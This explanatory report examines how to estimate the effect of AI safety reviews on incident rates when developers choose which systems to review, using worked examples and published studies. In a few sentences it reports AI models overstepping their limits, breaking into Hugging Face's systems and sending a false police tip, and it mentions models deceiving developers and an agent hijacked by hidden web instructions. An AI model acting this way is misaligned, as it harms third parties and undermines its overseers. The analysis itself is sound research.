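# Estimating the effect of safety reviews on AI incident rates when developers choose which systems to review

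## The question, the terms and a worked example

Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) test some of their systems for dangerous faults and release others with little or no testing. Some of these systems later cause harm. Estimating the effect of safety reviews on incident rates means using records of past reviews and harms to determine whether there would be fewer incidents if developers reviewed more systems.

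Incident records do not directly show whether safety reviews reduce incidents, because developers choose which systems to review and seldom choose at random. A company may send its most worrying system to outside testers and release a harmless one without review. The reviewed systems can then have more incidents than the unreviewed ones even if every review helped. Companies rarely write down why they chose one system over another, so an analyst cannot simply adjust for those reasons.

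Most of the methods come from medicine and economics, which have dealt with the same problem for decades. *Fostering the Ecosystem of AI for Social Impact* (Wilder and Zhou, 2025) describes evaluating deployed machine-learning models as "closer to causal inference" than to the usual tests on a computer, and advises AI researchers to borrow existing tools from medicine and economics.

### Terms

An *incident* is an event in which an AI system caused, or nearly caused, harm, such as a driverless car hitting a cyclist or narrowly missing one. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares the main definitions. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports, includes near misses, while the European Union's AI Act and the OECD, an intergovernmental economic body, count only harm that has happened. California's law on frontier models also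 covers some cases in which a model deceives its own developer before anyone is hurt. The choice of definition can change the estimated effect of a review, because a review that turned collisions into near misses would lower the number of incidents under the European definition but not under one that includes near misses.

The *incident rate* is the number of incidents divided by exposure, such as systems per year, miles driven or tasks run. *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance* (Santoro, 2026) points out that a doubling of reported harms could mean more failures, better reporting or twice as much use, and that a count alone cannot distinguish these. The best-measured case is driverless cars in California, where companies testing them must report every collision within ten days and their total miles every year (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026, *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public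 Health Lens*). Between December 2020 and November 2024, the number of driverless-car incidents in the AI Incident Database stayed flat, while incidents per million miles appeared to fall, although the decline could be due to chance (p = 0.274). For most other AI systems, nobody records exposure.

A *safety review* is any test, audit or red-team exercise (in which testers play the attacker) that a system may or may not receive. It is the "treatment" whose effect the analyst wants to know. When a review reveals a fault, the developer still has to repair the system, add a filter or postpone the release, so the effect of a review includes whatever the developer did about the findings. That effect is also an average over reviews that vary widely, from an afternoon of benchmark questions to six weeks of expert attack.

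The *potential outcomes* of a system are what would happen to it with a review and what would happen to it without one. Suppose a bank's developers red-team a customer-service chatbot in January. By December the bank knows whether the chatbot leaked customer data, but nobody can know whether it would have leaked data without the red-teaming. The outcome that didn't occur is called the *counterfactual*.

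Researchers can come closer to observing both outcomes in a laboratory. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) treats an incident report as a causal claim and tests it by rebuilding the situation. It runs the same AI model through many sessions with the suspected hazard and many without it, and the difference between the two harm rates estimates the hazard's contribution. A system in public use goes through each year only once, either with a review or without one, so researchers observe only one of the two outcomes.

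Defining two potential outcomes per system also assumes that reviewing one system doesn't affect the others. If a developer finds a fault by reviewing one chatbot and copies the repair into a related product that nobody reviewed, both products benefit, so comparing them makes the review look less useful than it was.

Four more terms describe effects and the main obstacle to measuring them.

- The *average effect* is the mean change in incident risk if developers reviewed every system instead of none. For AI hiring tools, it is the yearly risk across the whole market with universal review, minus the risk across the same market with no reviews.
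- The *effect on the reviewed* is the mean change in incident risk among the systems that developers did in fact review, for instance only those hiring tools whose makers paid for an audit.
- The *risk ratio* is the incident risk with review divided by the incident risk without it. A coding agent with a yearly risk of 3% after review and 6% without has a risk ratio of 0.5. A ratio below 1 means that review helps.
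- A *hidden confounder* is an unrecorded trait that affects both the chance of review and the chance of an incident. If engineers know that a medical chatbot tends to invent dosages but never note it down, that weakness makes them likelier to order a review and also makes harm likelier.

### A worked example

This example follows 1,000 invented AI systems for one year, during which each has at most one incident. Of these, 400 are high-hazard and 600 are low-hazard, and only the developers know which. Without a review, a high-hazard system has a 20% chance of an incident during the year and a low-hazard system has a 4% chance. A review halves both chances. The developers review 300 of the high-hazard systems and 100 of the low-hazard ones.

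| | High-hazard | Low-hazard | All systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of systems | 400 | 600 | 1,000 |
| Yearly risk without review | 20% | 4% | 10.4% |
| Yearly risk with review | 10% | 2% | 5.2% |
| Systems reviewed | 300 | 100 | 400 |
| Incidents among reviewed systems | 30 | 2 | 32 (8.0%) |
| Systems not reviewed | 100 | 500 | 600 |
| Incidents among unreviewed systems | 20 | 20 | 40 (6.7%) |

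An analyst who has the review and incident records but not the hazard levels sees only that there were 32 incidents among 400 reviewed systems and 40 among 600 unreviewed ones. The risks are 8.0% and 6.7%, a ratio of 1.2. If the analyst took this ratio as the effect of reviews, they would conclude that reviews raise the risk of an incident by a fifth, when the true ratio is 0.5, meaning that reviews halve the risk.

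Hazard level is the hidden confounder. Three quarters of the reviewed systems are high-hazard, compared with one sixth of the unreviewed ones, and this difference raises the reviewed group's overall incident rate by more than the reviews lower it. Reviewed systems have half the incident rate of unreviewed ones at each hazard level (10% against 20% for high-hazard systems, and 2% against 4% for low-hazard systems), but the analyst cannot make these comparisons without knowing each system's hazard level.

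Collecting more data in the same way would not correct the ratio of 1.2. The incident numbers in the table are exactly what the stated risks imply, with no random variation, so a million systems chosen for review in the same way would give the same ratio. If the developers had instead drawn lots to review 40% of each group, the reviewed systems would have shown a risk of 5.2% and the unreviewed ones 10.4%, which gives the correct ratio of 0.5.

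### Splitting the observed difference

The error has an exact size. Write $R=1$ for a system that its developer reviewed and $R=0$ for one that the developer did not. Write $Y(1)$ for the system's outcome with a review and $Y(0)$ for its outcome without one, where 1 means an incident and 0 means none. $E[\,\cdot \mid R=1]$ is the average over the reviewed systems. The difference that the analyst observes is

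$$E[Y(1)\mid R=1]-E[Y(0)\mid R=0].$$

Now subtract and add the same quantity, $E[Y(0)\mid R=1]$. This is the risk that the reviewed systems would have run if nobody had reviewed them. The total does not change, but it falls into two parts:

$$\underbrace{E[Y(1)\mid R=1]-E[Y(0)\mid R=1]}_{\text{effect on the reviewed}}+\underbrace{E[Y(0)\mid R=1]-E[Y(0)\mid R=0]}_{\text{selection bias}}.$$

The *effect on the reviewed* is the difference between the reviewed systems' risk with review and their risk without it. *Selection bias* is the difference in risk that would have existed between the reviewed and unreviewed systems even if no reviews had taken place.

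In the example, the 400 reviewed systems would have had 64 incidents without their reviews (60 among the high-hazard systems and 4 among the low-hazard ones), a risk of 16.0%. The effect on the reviewed is therefore 8.0 − 16.0 = −8.0 percentage points. The selection bias is 16.0 − 6.7 = +9.3 points. Together they make the observed difference:

**+1.3 = −8.0 + 9.3**

The analyst cannot find the 16.0% in any record. If the figure were 8.0%, the reviews would have had no effect, and if it were 6.7%, they would have raised the incident rate. All three figures are compatible with the same 32 and 40 incidents, so the analyst needs an assumption or another source of information to estimate the missing one. The bias can also run in the other direction. If the developers with the safest systems did most of the reviewing, the bias would be negative, and reviews would look better than they are.

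### Which effect matters for which decision

In the example, the average effect is smaller in percentage points than the effect on the reviewed. The 1,000 systems would have 104 incidents with no reviews and 52 with universal review, so the risk falls from 10.4% to 5.2%, a change of −5.2 points. The risk ratio is 0.5 for both effects. The point changes differ because the developers concentrated their reviews on high-hazard systems, where halving the risk prevents more incidents.

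Someone deciding whether to keep the present reviews needs the effect on the reviewed. Ending those reviews would raise the number of incidents among the 400 reviewed systems from 32 to 64. The average effect is the relevant figure for a rule that requires a review of every system, since it compares reviewing all systems with reviewing none.

If some developers already review voluntarily, a new rule requiring reviews affects only the rest. In the example, it would add 600 reviews and cut the incidents among those systems from 40 to 20, a change of −3.3 points. (The average effect is the weighted mean of the two groups: 0.4 × −8.0 + 0.6 × −3.3 = −5.2.) A regulator who applied the −8.0 points from the existing reviews to the other 600 systems would expect 48 fewer incidents and get 20 fewer. Even that reduction of 20 depends on compulsory reviews working as well as voluntary ones, and a developer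 who never wanted a review may do less about its findings.

### Direct evidence on AI safety reviews

As of December 2026, no published study appears to estimate the causal effect of safety reviews on AI incident rates, either from a randomised experiment or from records of past reviews. Sidhu and colleagues call incident analysis in AI safety "nascent". Abraham and colleagues compare incident trends before and after events such as a platform's new policy or a new law, but not before and after reviews of particular systems.

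Medical devices come closest, because the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) publishes records of both the devices it authorises and the recalls that follow. In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025) matched 950 AI devices to recall records and found recalls for 60 of them. After adjustment for manufacturer type, year of clearance and medical specialty, the odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices without reported clinical validation as for devices with it (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7).

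Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, followed 903 devices. Manufacturers recalled 2.6% of those with a clinical performance study and 7.8% of those without one, a raw ratio of about 0.33. The gap is much smaller after adjusting for other traits. For a typical radiology device with no reported safety problems, the model estimates a one-year recall risk of 3.7% with a study (interval 1.2% to 12.7%) and 4.9% without one (1.6% to 16.8%). The ratio is about 0.75, but the wide intervals show large uncertainty. Some of the shrinkage may come from the statistical model, which deliberately pulls weak associations towards zero, so it should not all be attributed to confounding.

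Both results are associations, and selection could account for much of them. A careful manufacturer may both run a clinical study and build a better device, so the study can appear to have an effect that is due to the manufacturer's care. The type of product matters too, since manufacturers recalled 12.1% of the devices that combined software with hardware, against 2.1% of standalone software. Recalls are also an imperfect measure of incidents, because a recall depends on someone noticing a fault and deciding to act.

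An older case is the Gender Shades audit of face-analysis software, which publicly named IBM, Microsoft and Megvii for high error rates on darker-skinned women. Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, tested the three companies' products again and found that all three had released new versions within seven months of the original audit. Errors on darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7% to 30.4%. Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had left out, still had much higher error rates for this group. The speed of the response makes it likely that the audit played a part. But there are only five companies, and without earlier scores for Amazon and Kairos we can't tell whether they were improving too. Fewer errors on a benchmark also may not mean less harm in use. *Saving Face* (2020) found that Amazon and Microsoft had their smallest disparities in gender classification, a task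 on which both had faced public audits, so companies may have improved mainly where they expected another test.

Other studies look only at systems that had incidents. *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (2026), for example, uses the AI Incident Database to examine whether oversight duties took effect when systems caused harm. Such work can describe how oversight failed, but it cannot show whether oversight lowers risk, because it leaves out the systems that had no incident. In the worked example, unreviewed systems account for 40 of the 72 incidents, or 56%, but they also make up 60% of all the systems, so the 56% is not evidence that reviews reduce incidents.

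*Agent Safety Should Be a Runtime Contract* (2026) fills in the missing potential outcome by judgement. Its authors assessed whether layered technical safeguards would have prevented each of 52 publicly reported incidents, and rated 40 as fully preventable and 11 as partly preventable. They do not present these ratings as causal proof for each incident. The safeguards are also controls on a running system, and a review might not have led a developer to install them.

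Golbin-Blumenfeld, Bernard and De Lallo (2025), in *Quantifying the value of Responsible AI*, written for the consultancy PwC, report that strong responsible-AI programmes cut the frequency of incidents by as much as half. This result comes from a simulation of companies in which the effectiveness of the programmes is one of 22 input variables. The baseline risk of 2% a year is largely guesswork. They divided 233 reported incidents by about a million organisations that use AI, then multiplied by ten to account for publicised incidents missing from the database and by ten again for incidents that never became public. They acknowledge that little data exists on how often AI incidents occur. The halving of risk in the worked example is also an assumption, chosen to make the arithmetic easy.

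## How developers choose which AI systems to review

Company documents and research on AI auditing suggest seven main reasons why developers review some systems and not others: capability thresholds, legal duties, staff concerns, earlier incidents, launch schedules, the capacity of outside evaluators and customer demands. Outside analysts can find signs of some of these in public records, but seldom for every system.

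### Capability thresholds

Many leading developers publish a safety framework, a policy that describes which dangerous abilities they test for and what they will do if a model has them. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, for example, has three tiers for cyber-attacks. A model in the lowest tier gives about as much help as public sources, while one in the highest may be able to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. Before releasing a covered model, OpenAI runs evaluations to see whether its scores suggest a new tier. The company also considers red-teaming by experts and tests by outsiders, and describes the final decision as a "holistic judgment". OpenAI has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold because it could not rule that out.

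Developers test a model more when they suspect it is near a threshold. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported preliminary evidence that the company's forthcoming model Astra might reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. OpenAI ran additional evaluations, and two weeks later its *Path to Astra* announced that the company believed Astra did reach that level. Outsiders can follow this sequence because OpenAI published it. If the extra tests had ruled out the danger, OpenAI might not have announced anything, and an analyst would not have known about the tests.

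OpenAI has since described separate stages for research, staff use and public release in *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026. A model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before the model moves to the next stage, according to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). Before staff use, OpenAI tests whether the model bypasses security restrictions and replays records of employees' coding sessions to see how it behaves. Before release, the company runs more evaluations and re-examines the warnings its monitoring systems raised during staff use. Outside organisations test only the most capable models.

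If OpenAI reviews every frontier model, none of its frontier models can serve as an unreviewed comparison (a lack of overlap). The reviews still vary in depth, with more capable models reviewed more deeply. OpenAI publishes evaluation results for its leading models in a "system card", so an analyst can often see what the company tested. A model that is never released may have no system card.

Other companies' decisions are harder to reconstruct. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria taken from risk management in other industries. Scores ranged from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%. Most companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps such as pausing development. An analyst reading such a framework cannot work out which models should have received extra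 tests, or check whether they did.

### Legal duties

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) explains that California's law on frontier models, SB 53, requires large developers to publish a framework but lets them design their own risk management. New York and Illinois have adopted similar approaches. Two companies under the same law can therefore owe different reviews. A developer that violates its own framework risks a fine of up to $1 million per violation, although Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what would count as a violation. A company that commits to little in its framework has few commitments it could be fined for breaking.

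In the European Union, developers of the most powerful general-purpose models can show that they comply with the AI Act by signing a code of practice, which calls for outside evaluators to have adequate access and time. Legal duties are the easiest of the seven reasons for outsiders to see, since the laws and many of the frameworks are public. It is harder to tell whether they apply to a particular model, because that depends partly on how much computing power was used to train it, which an outsider may not know.

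### Staff worries and earlier incidents

OpenAI expects to learn of possible safety incidents partly through employee reports. 日本時事新聞 reports that, under the company's disclosure policy, any employee can propose publishing an incident, and an internal safety group decides if staff disagree. But if a concern leads to a review and the developer fixes the problem without announcing it, there may be no public record. Staff concerns are the closest real counterpart to the hazard level in the worked example, because developers act on them and analysts don't have access to them.

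Earlier incidents are more visible, if the company discloses them. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that, during limited use by staff, failed in ways existing tests had not caught. OpenAI paused access, built new evaluations from the failures and added safeguards before restoring access. The company also tightened its requirements for training, testing and release after its models broke into the systems of the AI model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July 2026.

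When an incident prompts a review, a table that shows only that a system had both in the same year would make the incident look like a failure of the review. An analyst needs the dates to tell which came first. These reviews also complicate comparisons over time.

Some companies may hold better records of their reasons than they publish. OpenAI writes down why it considers a covered model's remaining risk acceptable. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued in September 2026 that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward. With access to such files, researchers could compare models that their developers had judged equally dangerous, but they would still lack files for systems that nobody assessed.

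### Schedules, evaluators and customers

A launch date can limit a review or rule it out. The EU code calls for at least 20 business days for most outside evaluations, but evaluators had only one week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026). With three weeks or less, evaluators usually lack time to design new tests or rerun failed ones, so they may find only the obvious faults. Longer tests can delay a release, and the developer may change the model during the tests.

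Release dates are public, and developers sometimes publish how long evaluators had to test a system. They rarely publish the release date they had planned or the tests they dropped to meet it. If records list a system only as "externally tested", a week of testing and a month would also count as the same treatment.

Outside evaluators can examine only a limited number of systems, and they need the developer's consent to see anything that is not public. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes participation as voluntary and concentrated among a few developers, who can influence when the assessment happens, what it covers and what the evaluators publish. Some system cards do not name the evaluators. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government testing body, also works in partnership with developers and is not seeking to impose requirements on them, according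 to its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026).

Outside evaluators' access to AI systems is changing, but so far only for a few organisations. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* notes that outsiders have mostly tested models through external interfaces before release. It recommends giving evaluators continuous access inside companies, with public reports at least every quarter. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced a pilot with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the access appears much more restricted than the "employee level" access that chief executive Sam Altman had promised. Analysts have no list of the evaluators OpenAI turned down or of the systems that evaluators had no time to review.

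Developers also seek reviews to attract customers. Brundage and colleagues expect audits to help developers win contracts with governments and regulated industries, and they describe a proposed insurance standard that takes account of audits. Companies tend to publicise certificates to show customers, while the contract or insurance policy that prompted the audit usually stays private. A certificate may not cover the AI system's behaviour. In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that makers of AI agents for businesses define safety mainly through compliance and data security rather than through tests of the agent itself.

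### When hazard drives review

When developers choose systems to review based on capability thresholds, staff worries or earlier incidents, they direct reviews towards the systems most likely to cause harm. In the worked example, reviewed systems therefore had a higher incident rate than unreviewed ones, even though the reviews reduced incidents.

Medical researchers call this *confounding by indication*. An indication is the reason for giving a treatment. Doctors prescribe blood-pressure drugs to people with high blood pressure, who are already more likely to have a stroke. If the drugs remove only part of that extra risk, people who take them will have more strokes than people who don't, and the drugs will seem to cause strokes in a naive comparison. The same problem arises when safety inspectors target the worst factories.

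The way developers choose systems for review can also distort comparisons among systems that all had some review. OpenAI reserves outside testing for its most capable models, so the models with the most extensive reviews could have the most incidents, even if each extra test made them safer. Researchers often infer that a treatment works when people who receive more of it do better, but the same reasoning could mislead them about safety reviews.

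### When careful developers review more

If mainly careful developers review their systems, the bias is in the opposite direction, and reviews look more effective than they are. These developers may also train their staff better, release products more slowly and monitor them more closely, all of which prevent incidents even without a review.

In a separate set of 1,000 invented systems, reviews have no effect. Careful developers made 400 of the systems, each with a 4% chance of an incident during the year, and careless developers made the other 600, each with a 20% chance. The careful developers reviewed 300 of their systems, and the careless developers reviewed 100 of theirs.

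| | Careful developers | Careless developers | All systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of systems | 400 | 600 | 1,000 |
| Yearly risk, with or without review | 4% | 20% | 13.6% |
| Systems reviewed | 300 | 100 | 400 |
| Incidents among reviewed systems | 12 | 20 | 32 (8.0%) |
| Systems not reviewed | 100 | 500 | 600 |
| Incidents among unreviewed systems | 4 | 100 | 104 (17.3%) |

The risk ratio is 8.0 / 17.3 = 0.46, so a review that has no effect appears to cut the risk by more than half. Requiring reviews of the other 600 systems would prevent none of their 104 incidents, but a regulator who believed this figure would expect it to prevent about 56.

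A harmful review could also look useful. Suppose passing a review made developers overconfident, so they dropped other precautions and the risk rose by half. The reviewed systems would then have 48 incidents instead of 32, a risk of 12.0%. That is still well below 17.3%, giving a ratio of 0.69.

The reviewed systems had 32 incidents among 400 in both the original example and this one. A company that kept records only of its reviewed systems could not tell a review that halves the risk from one that does nothing.

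The selection bias is also the same size in both, with the opposite sign. When there are only two kinds of system, it has a simple formula:

$$\text{selection bias}=(h_1-h_0)\times(r_H-r_L)$$

Here $h_1$ is the share of high-risk systems among the reviewed ones and $h_0$ is their share among the unreviewed ones. The yearly risks without a review are $r_H$ for high-risk systems and $r_L$ for low-risk systems. In the original example, the bias is (75.0% − 16.7%) × (20 − 4) = +9.3 percentage points. In the new example, where careless developers' systems are the high-risk ones, it is (25.0% − 83.3%) × (20 − 4) = −9.3 points. The sign of the bias depends only on which group has the larger share of high-risk systems. An analyst who knew which group that was would know whether the comparison made reviews look too good or too bad, even without knowing the size of the bias.

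There is some reason to expect this kind of selection in AI. Brundage and colleagues warn that if only some developers take part in audits, the responsible ones will bear the costs while the public remains exposed to the industry's weakest companies. The lower recall rates of medical devices with clinical studies would fit this pattern. The wide range of framework scores also suggests that developers differ in how careful they are, although Stelling and colleagues scored written commitments, which a company may not keep.

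### Both directions at once

The two kinds of selection can operate together, because hazard may determine which products a company reviews while carefulness determines how many. A careful company might review the five riskiest of its 20 products, while a careless company reviews none. The two biases then partly cancel in a comparison across the whole market, but there is no reason to expect them to cancel exactly.

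Comparing products from the same company would remove the differences in care between companies, but not the company's tendency to review its riskiest products. Because these two biases work in opposite directions, removing only the first could move the estimate further from the truth.

The direction of the bias from the other reasons for review is less clear. A rushed launch probably makes reviews look better than they are, since a developer short of time may skip the review and release a less finished product. Customer demands could have the same effect if companies that serve hospitals and banks are more careful in general, or the opposite effect if those uses are more dangerous. Laws that apply only to the most powerful models will tend to add reviews where the potential harm is greatest. No study has measured how much each reason contributes, so an analyst should not assume the bias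 runs in a particular direction for AI as a whole.

### Testing and incidents in the AI Agent Index

The most detailed public list of which AI systems get tested covers agents, systems that can carry out tasks with limited human involvement. Staufer and colleagues collected public information on 30 prominent agents up to 31 December 2025. They found documented third-party testing for three (Anthropic Claude, OpenAI ChatGPT and OpenAI Codex) and no information about any for 23. They do not explain the status of the other four. One may be HubSpot's Breeze, which had a penetration test (a simulated break-in) with no published methods or results.

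They found a past incident or a reported security concern for eight agents: OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude Code, Microsoft's Copilot Studio, Google's Gemini Enterprise, Perplexity's Comet, Opera's Neon, ServiceNow's AI Agents and Manus AI. Only ChatGPT is on both lists.

| | Known incident or concern | None known | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third-party testing documented | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Third-party testing not documented | 7 | 20 | 27 |

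The incident rates are 33% for agents with documented testing and 26% for the rest, a ratio of 1.3. But the result depends heavily on which product "Claude" refers to on the testing list. The Index treats Claude, the chat assistant, and Claude Code, a tool for programming and other computer tasks, as separate products. It puts Claude on the testing list and Claude Code on the incident list. Yet Claude Code was the only agent for which Staufer and colleagues found information in all eight safety fields, so the "Claude" on the testing list may be Claude Code. If so, the rates would be 67% (2 of 3) and 22% (6 of 27), a ratio of 3.0. These numbers are too small to support any conclusion about whether testing prevents incidents.

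These cases are mainly useful for showing which products get tested and which get watched. The only documented third-party tests involve products from two large developers. Perplexity's Comet, a web browser with a built-in agent, had no documented third-party testing, but security researchers found several ways to hijack it with instructions hidden in web pages. The incident list includes such concerns as well as actual harm, so a product can be listed because someone examined it closely.

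Undisclosed tests also make it harder to tell which systems were reviewed. Staufer and colleagues wrote "none found" when they could find no public information and "none" only when they could confirm that something was absent. An analyst who treated both as "not reviewed" would put some reviewed systems in the wrong group. The companies did little to fill the gaps, commenting substantively on the entries for only four of the 30 agents.

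Secret reviews would bias the result even if developers chose systems at random. Suppose the developers in the original worked example had randomly chosen 40% of each kind of system to review, then kept a random half of the reviews secret. The 200 systems with published reviews would have a risk of 5.2%. The other 800 would include 200 secretly reviewed systems, which would lower that group's risk from 10.4% to 9.1%. The risk ratio would be 0.57 instead of the true 0.5, so reviews would look less effective than they were.

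## How incidents get into the data

When reviews are kept secret, some reviewed systems are counted as unreviewed. Incident counts are also incomplete, because an incident reaches a database only if someone notices it, connects it to an AI system and makes it public. A safety review can change the chance of each of these steps, so the recorded effect of reviews can differ from the true effect even if developers choose systems for review at random.

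### From an incident to a database entry

Suppose a bank's chatbot shows one customer another customer's balance. The leak has to pass through six stages before an analyst can count it, and an earlier review of the chatbot could affect each stage.

| Stage | What has to happen | What an earlier review might change |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Someone notices the leak | Engineers may have added logs and alerts after the review |
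| Attribution | The bank traces the leak to the chatbot, not to a clerk or a hacker | Engineers who have seen a similar fault know where to look |
| Recording | An employee writes it down as an incident | Staff may have a reporting form, or may avoid putting a known fault in writing |
| Disclosure | The bank or an outsider makes it public | The bank may have promised openness, or may fear admitting that it missed a fault |
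| Capture | Database editors find the report | Journalists may follow a product more closely after a published test |
| Scope | The leak meets the database's definition of an incident | Repairs may have reduced a leak to a near miss, which some definitions exclude |

Detection can take months even at a leading developer. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, describes an Anthropic model that sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police during testing in July 2026. Anthropic noticed in late September. An analyst counting the summer's incidents on 1 September would have missed it.

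Attribution is often uncertain. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 487 public records of failures and security flaws involving AI agents, and marks the AI's causal role as debatable in 113 of them. For open models, which anyone can download and run, the developer may never learn what happened. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) therefore calls for reporting to cover everyone who supplies or deploys a model.

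Companies also have legal reasons not to write incidents down. Sean McGregor, who founded the AI Incident Database, explains in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (2026) that people suing a company can obtain its internal records of harm. Many companies instead collect user complaints and bug reports, which serve some of the same purposes but aren't called incidents. A past review could make a company more reluctant to keep records, because a review that had warned of the fault would show that the company knew about it.

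Few incidents become public through the companies responsible. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) matched 1,901 incidents to the US securities filings of the companies involved and found that the companies had reported fewer than 2%. Incident databases rely mainly on the press. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) says they tend to over-represent sudden, dramatic events reported in English.

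A single entry can also represent one harm or thousands. Mengesha and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database for conversations in which chatbots encouraged suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or failed to discourage them. They found 12 entries for 2025, which together represented about 10,000 to 110,000 such conversations.

Aviation shows that much better coverage is possible. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) cites an estimate that 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft are reported to the US aviation regulator. Most of those reports come through one central system, but at least ten others contribute.

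The chance that an incident reaches the database is the product of its chances of passing each of the six stages, so small changes compound. If a review made an incident 12% more likely to pass each stage, the incident would be about twice as likely to reach the database (1.12⁶ ≈ 2).

### Differential detection

Call the share of incidents that pass all six stages the *detection rate*. If it differs between reviewed and unreviewed systems, the recorded risk ratio is wrong by a simple factor:

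$$\text{recorded risk ratio}=\text{true risk ratio}\times\frac{\text{detection rate if reviewed}}{\text{detection rate if unreviewed}}$$

Suppose the developers in the worked example had chosen at random which systems to review, so that the true risks were 5.2% for reviewed systems and 10.4% for unreviewed ones. If the database captured 90% of incidents in reviewed systems and 45% of those in unreviewed systems, it would show a risk of 4.7% in both groups. The recorded ratio would be 0.5 × 90/45 = 1.0, so reviews would appear to have no effect even though they halve the risk.

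If the two detection rates were swapped, the recorded ratio would be 0.25, half the true ratio, so reviews would look more effective than they are. Even a review with no effect would appear to halve the risk.

If the database missed half the incidents in each group, the ratio would still be 0.5, but the difference in risk would shrink from −5.2 percentage points to −2.6. A regulator would then expect reviews to prevent only half as many incidents as they do.

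Errors from selection and detection multiply. In the original example, developers mostly reviewed high-hazard systems. If 90% of incidents were detected in reviewed systems and 45% in unreviewed ones, the database would contain about 29 of the 32 incidents in reviewed systems and 18 of the 40 in unreviewed ones. The recorded risks would be 7.2% and 3.0%, a ratio of 2.4 instead of the 1.2 from complete records.

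Detection rates can differ between reviewed and unreviewed systems even if reviews don't affect detection. Suppose that people notice 90% of incidents in high-hazard systems and 30% of those in low-hazard systems, whether or not anyone reviewed them. Because most reviewed systems are high-hazard, the database would capture 86% of the reviewed group's incidents and 60% of the unreviewed group's. The recorded ratio would rise from 1.2 to 1.7. An analyst who knew the hazard levels could avoid this error by comparing systems within each level.

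A review can also change which kinds of incident remain. If reviewers mostly find obvious faults and developers repair them, the remaining incidents will be harder to notice. The detection rate for reviewed systems then falls, which makes the review look more effective than it is.

To correct the ratio, an analyst needs to know how many incidents are missing from each group. Epidemiologists sometimes estimate missing cases from the overlap between two lists. If one database contains 30 incidents, another contains 20, and 10 appear in both, the first contains half of the incidents in the second. If it also contains half of all incidents, there were about 60 in total. Repeating the calculation separately for reviewed and unreviewed systems would give a detection rate for each.

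This method assumes that appearing on one list doesn't make an incident more likely to appear on the other. AI incident databases draw on many of the same news stories, so their overlap would make coverage look more complete than it is. Kumar and colleagues warn that they cannot tell from the duplicates among their sources how many events nobody disclosed.

Inspecting a random sample of activity logs from both groups in the same way would be more reliable. Analysts can also restrict the comparison to harms that are hard to miss, such as deaths, though these are rare. If the detection rates remain unknown, analysts can put bounds on the result by recalculating it over a range of plausible rates.

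### The AI Incident Database and California's collision reports

California's mandatory collision reports for driverless cars offer a rare check on the AI Incident Database, which is based on news reports. Abraham and colleagues compared the collision reports month by month with the database's driverless-car entries. They report 85 months of overlap, but their stated dates, January 2019 to February 2025, span only 74.

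The correlation between the two monthly counts was 0.123, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means the counts rose and fell exactly in step. Allowing for a two-month delay in press coverage raised the correlation only to 0.199, which was not statistically significant, so slow reporting does not explain the mismatch.

Abraham and colleagues also used each source to sort the months into six phases, such as "rapid expansion", based on the level and trend of incidents. The two sources gave the same phase in 15.3% of months, when chance alone would produce 9.7%. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, was (15.3 − 9.7) / (100 − 9.7) = 0.062, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The database had no incidents in 46 of the months, although companies reported at least one collision to California in every month.

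Some of this disagreement comes from differences in scope. The database includes incidents outside California and some involving Tesla's driver-assistance software, while the state's records include minor collisions that few newspapers would cover. The two counts would differ even if the database missed nothing within its scope. The comparison shows that the database is a poor substitute for collision reports, but it does not show what share of collisions the database missed.

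Press attention can reverse the apparent direction of a change in incident rates. Cruise, a driverless-taxi company, suspended its operations in October 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. Its reported collisions in California fell from between six and eight a month to almost none. In the AI Incident Database, however, driverless-car incidents rose slightly over the following six months. Abraham and colleagues attribute the rise to media coverage, though none of their before-and-after tests of such events reached statistical significance. A widely publicised safety review could have the same effect if it led reporters to write about incidents they would otherwise have ignored.

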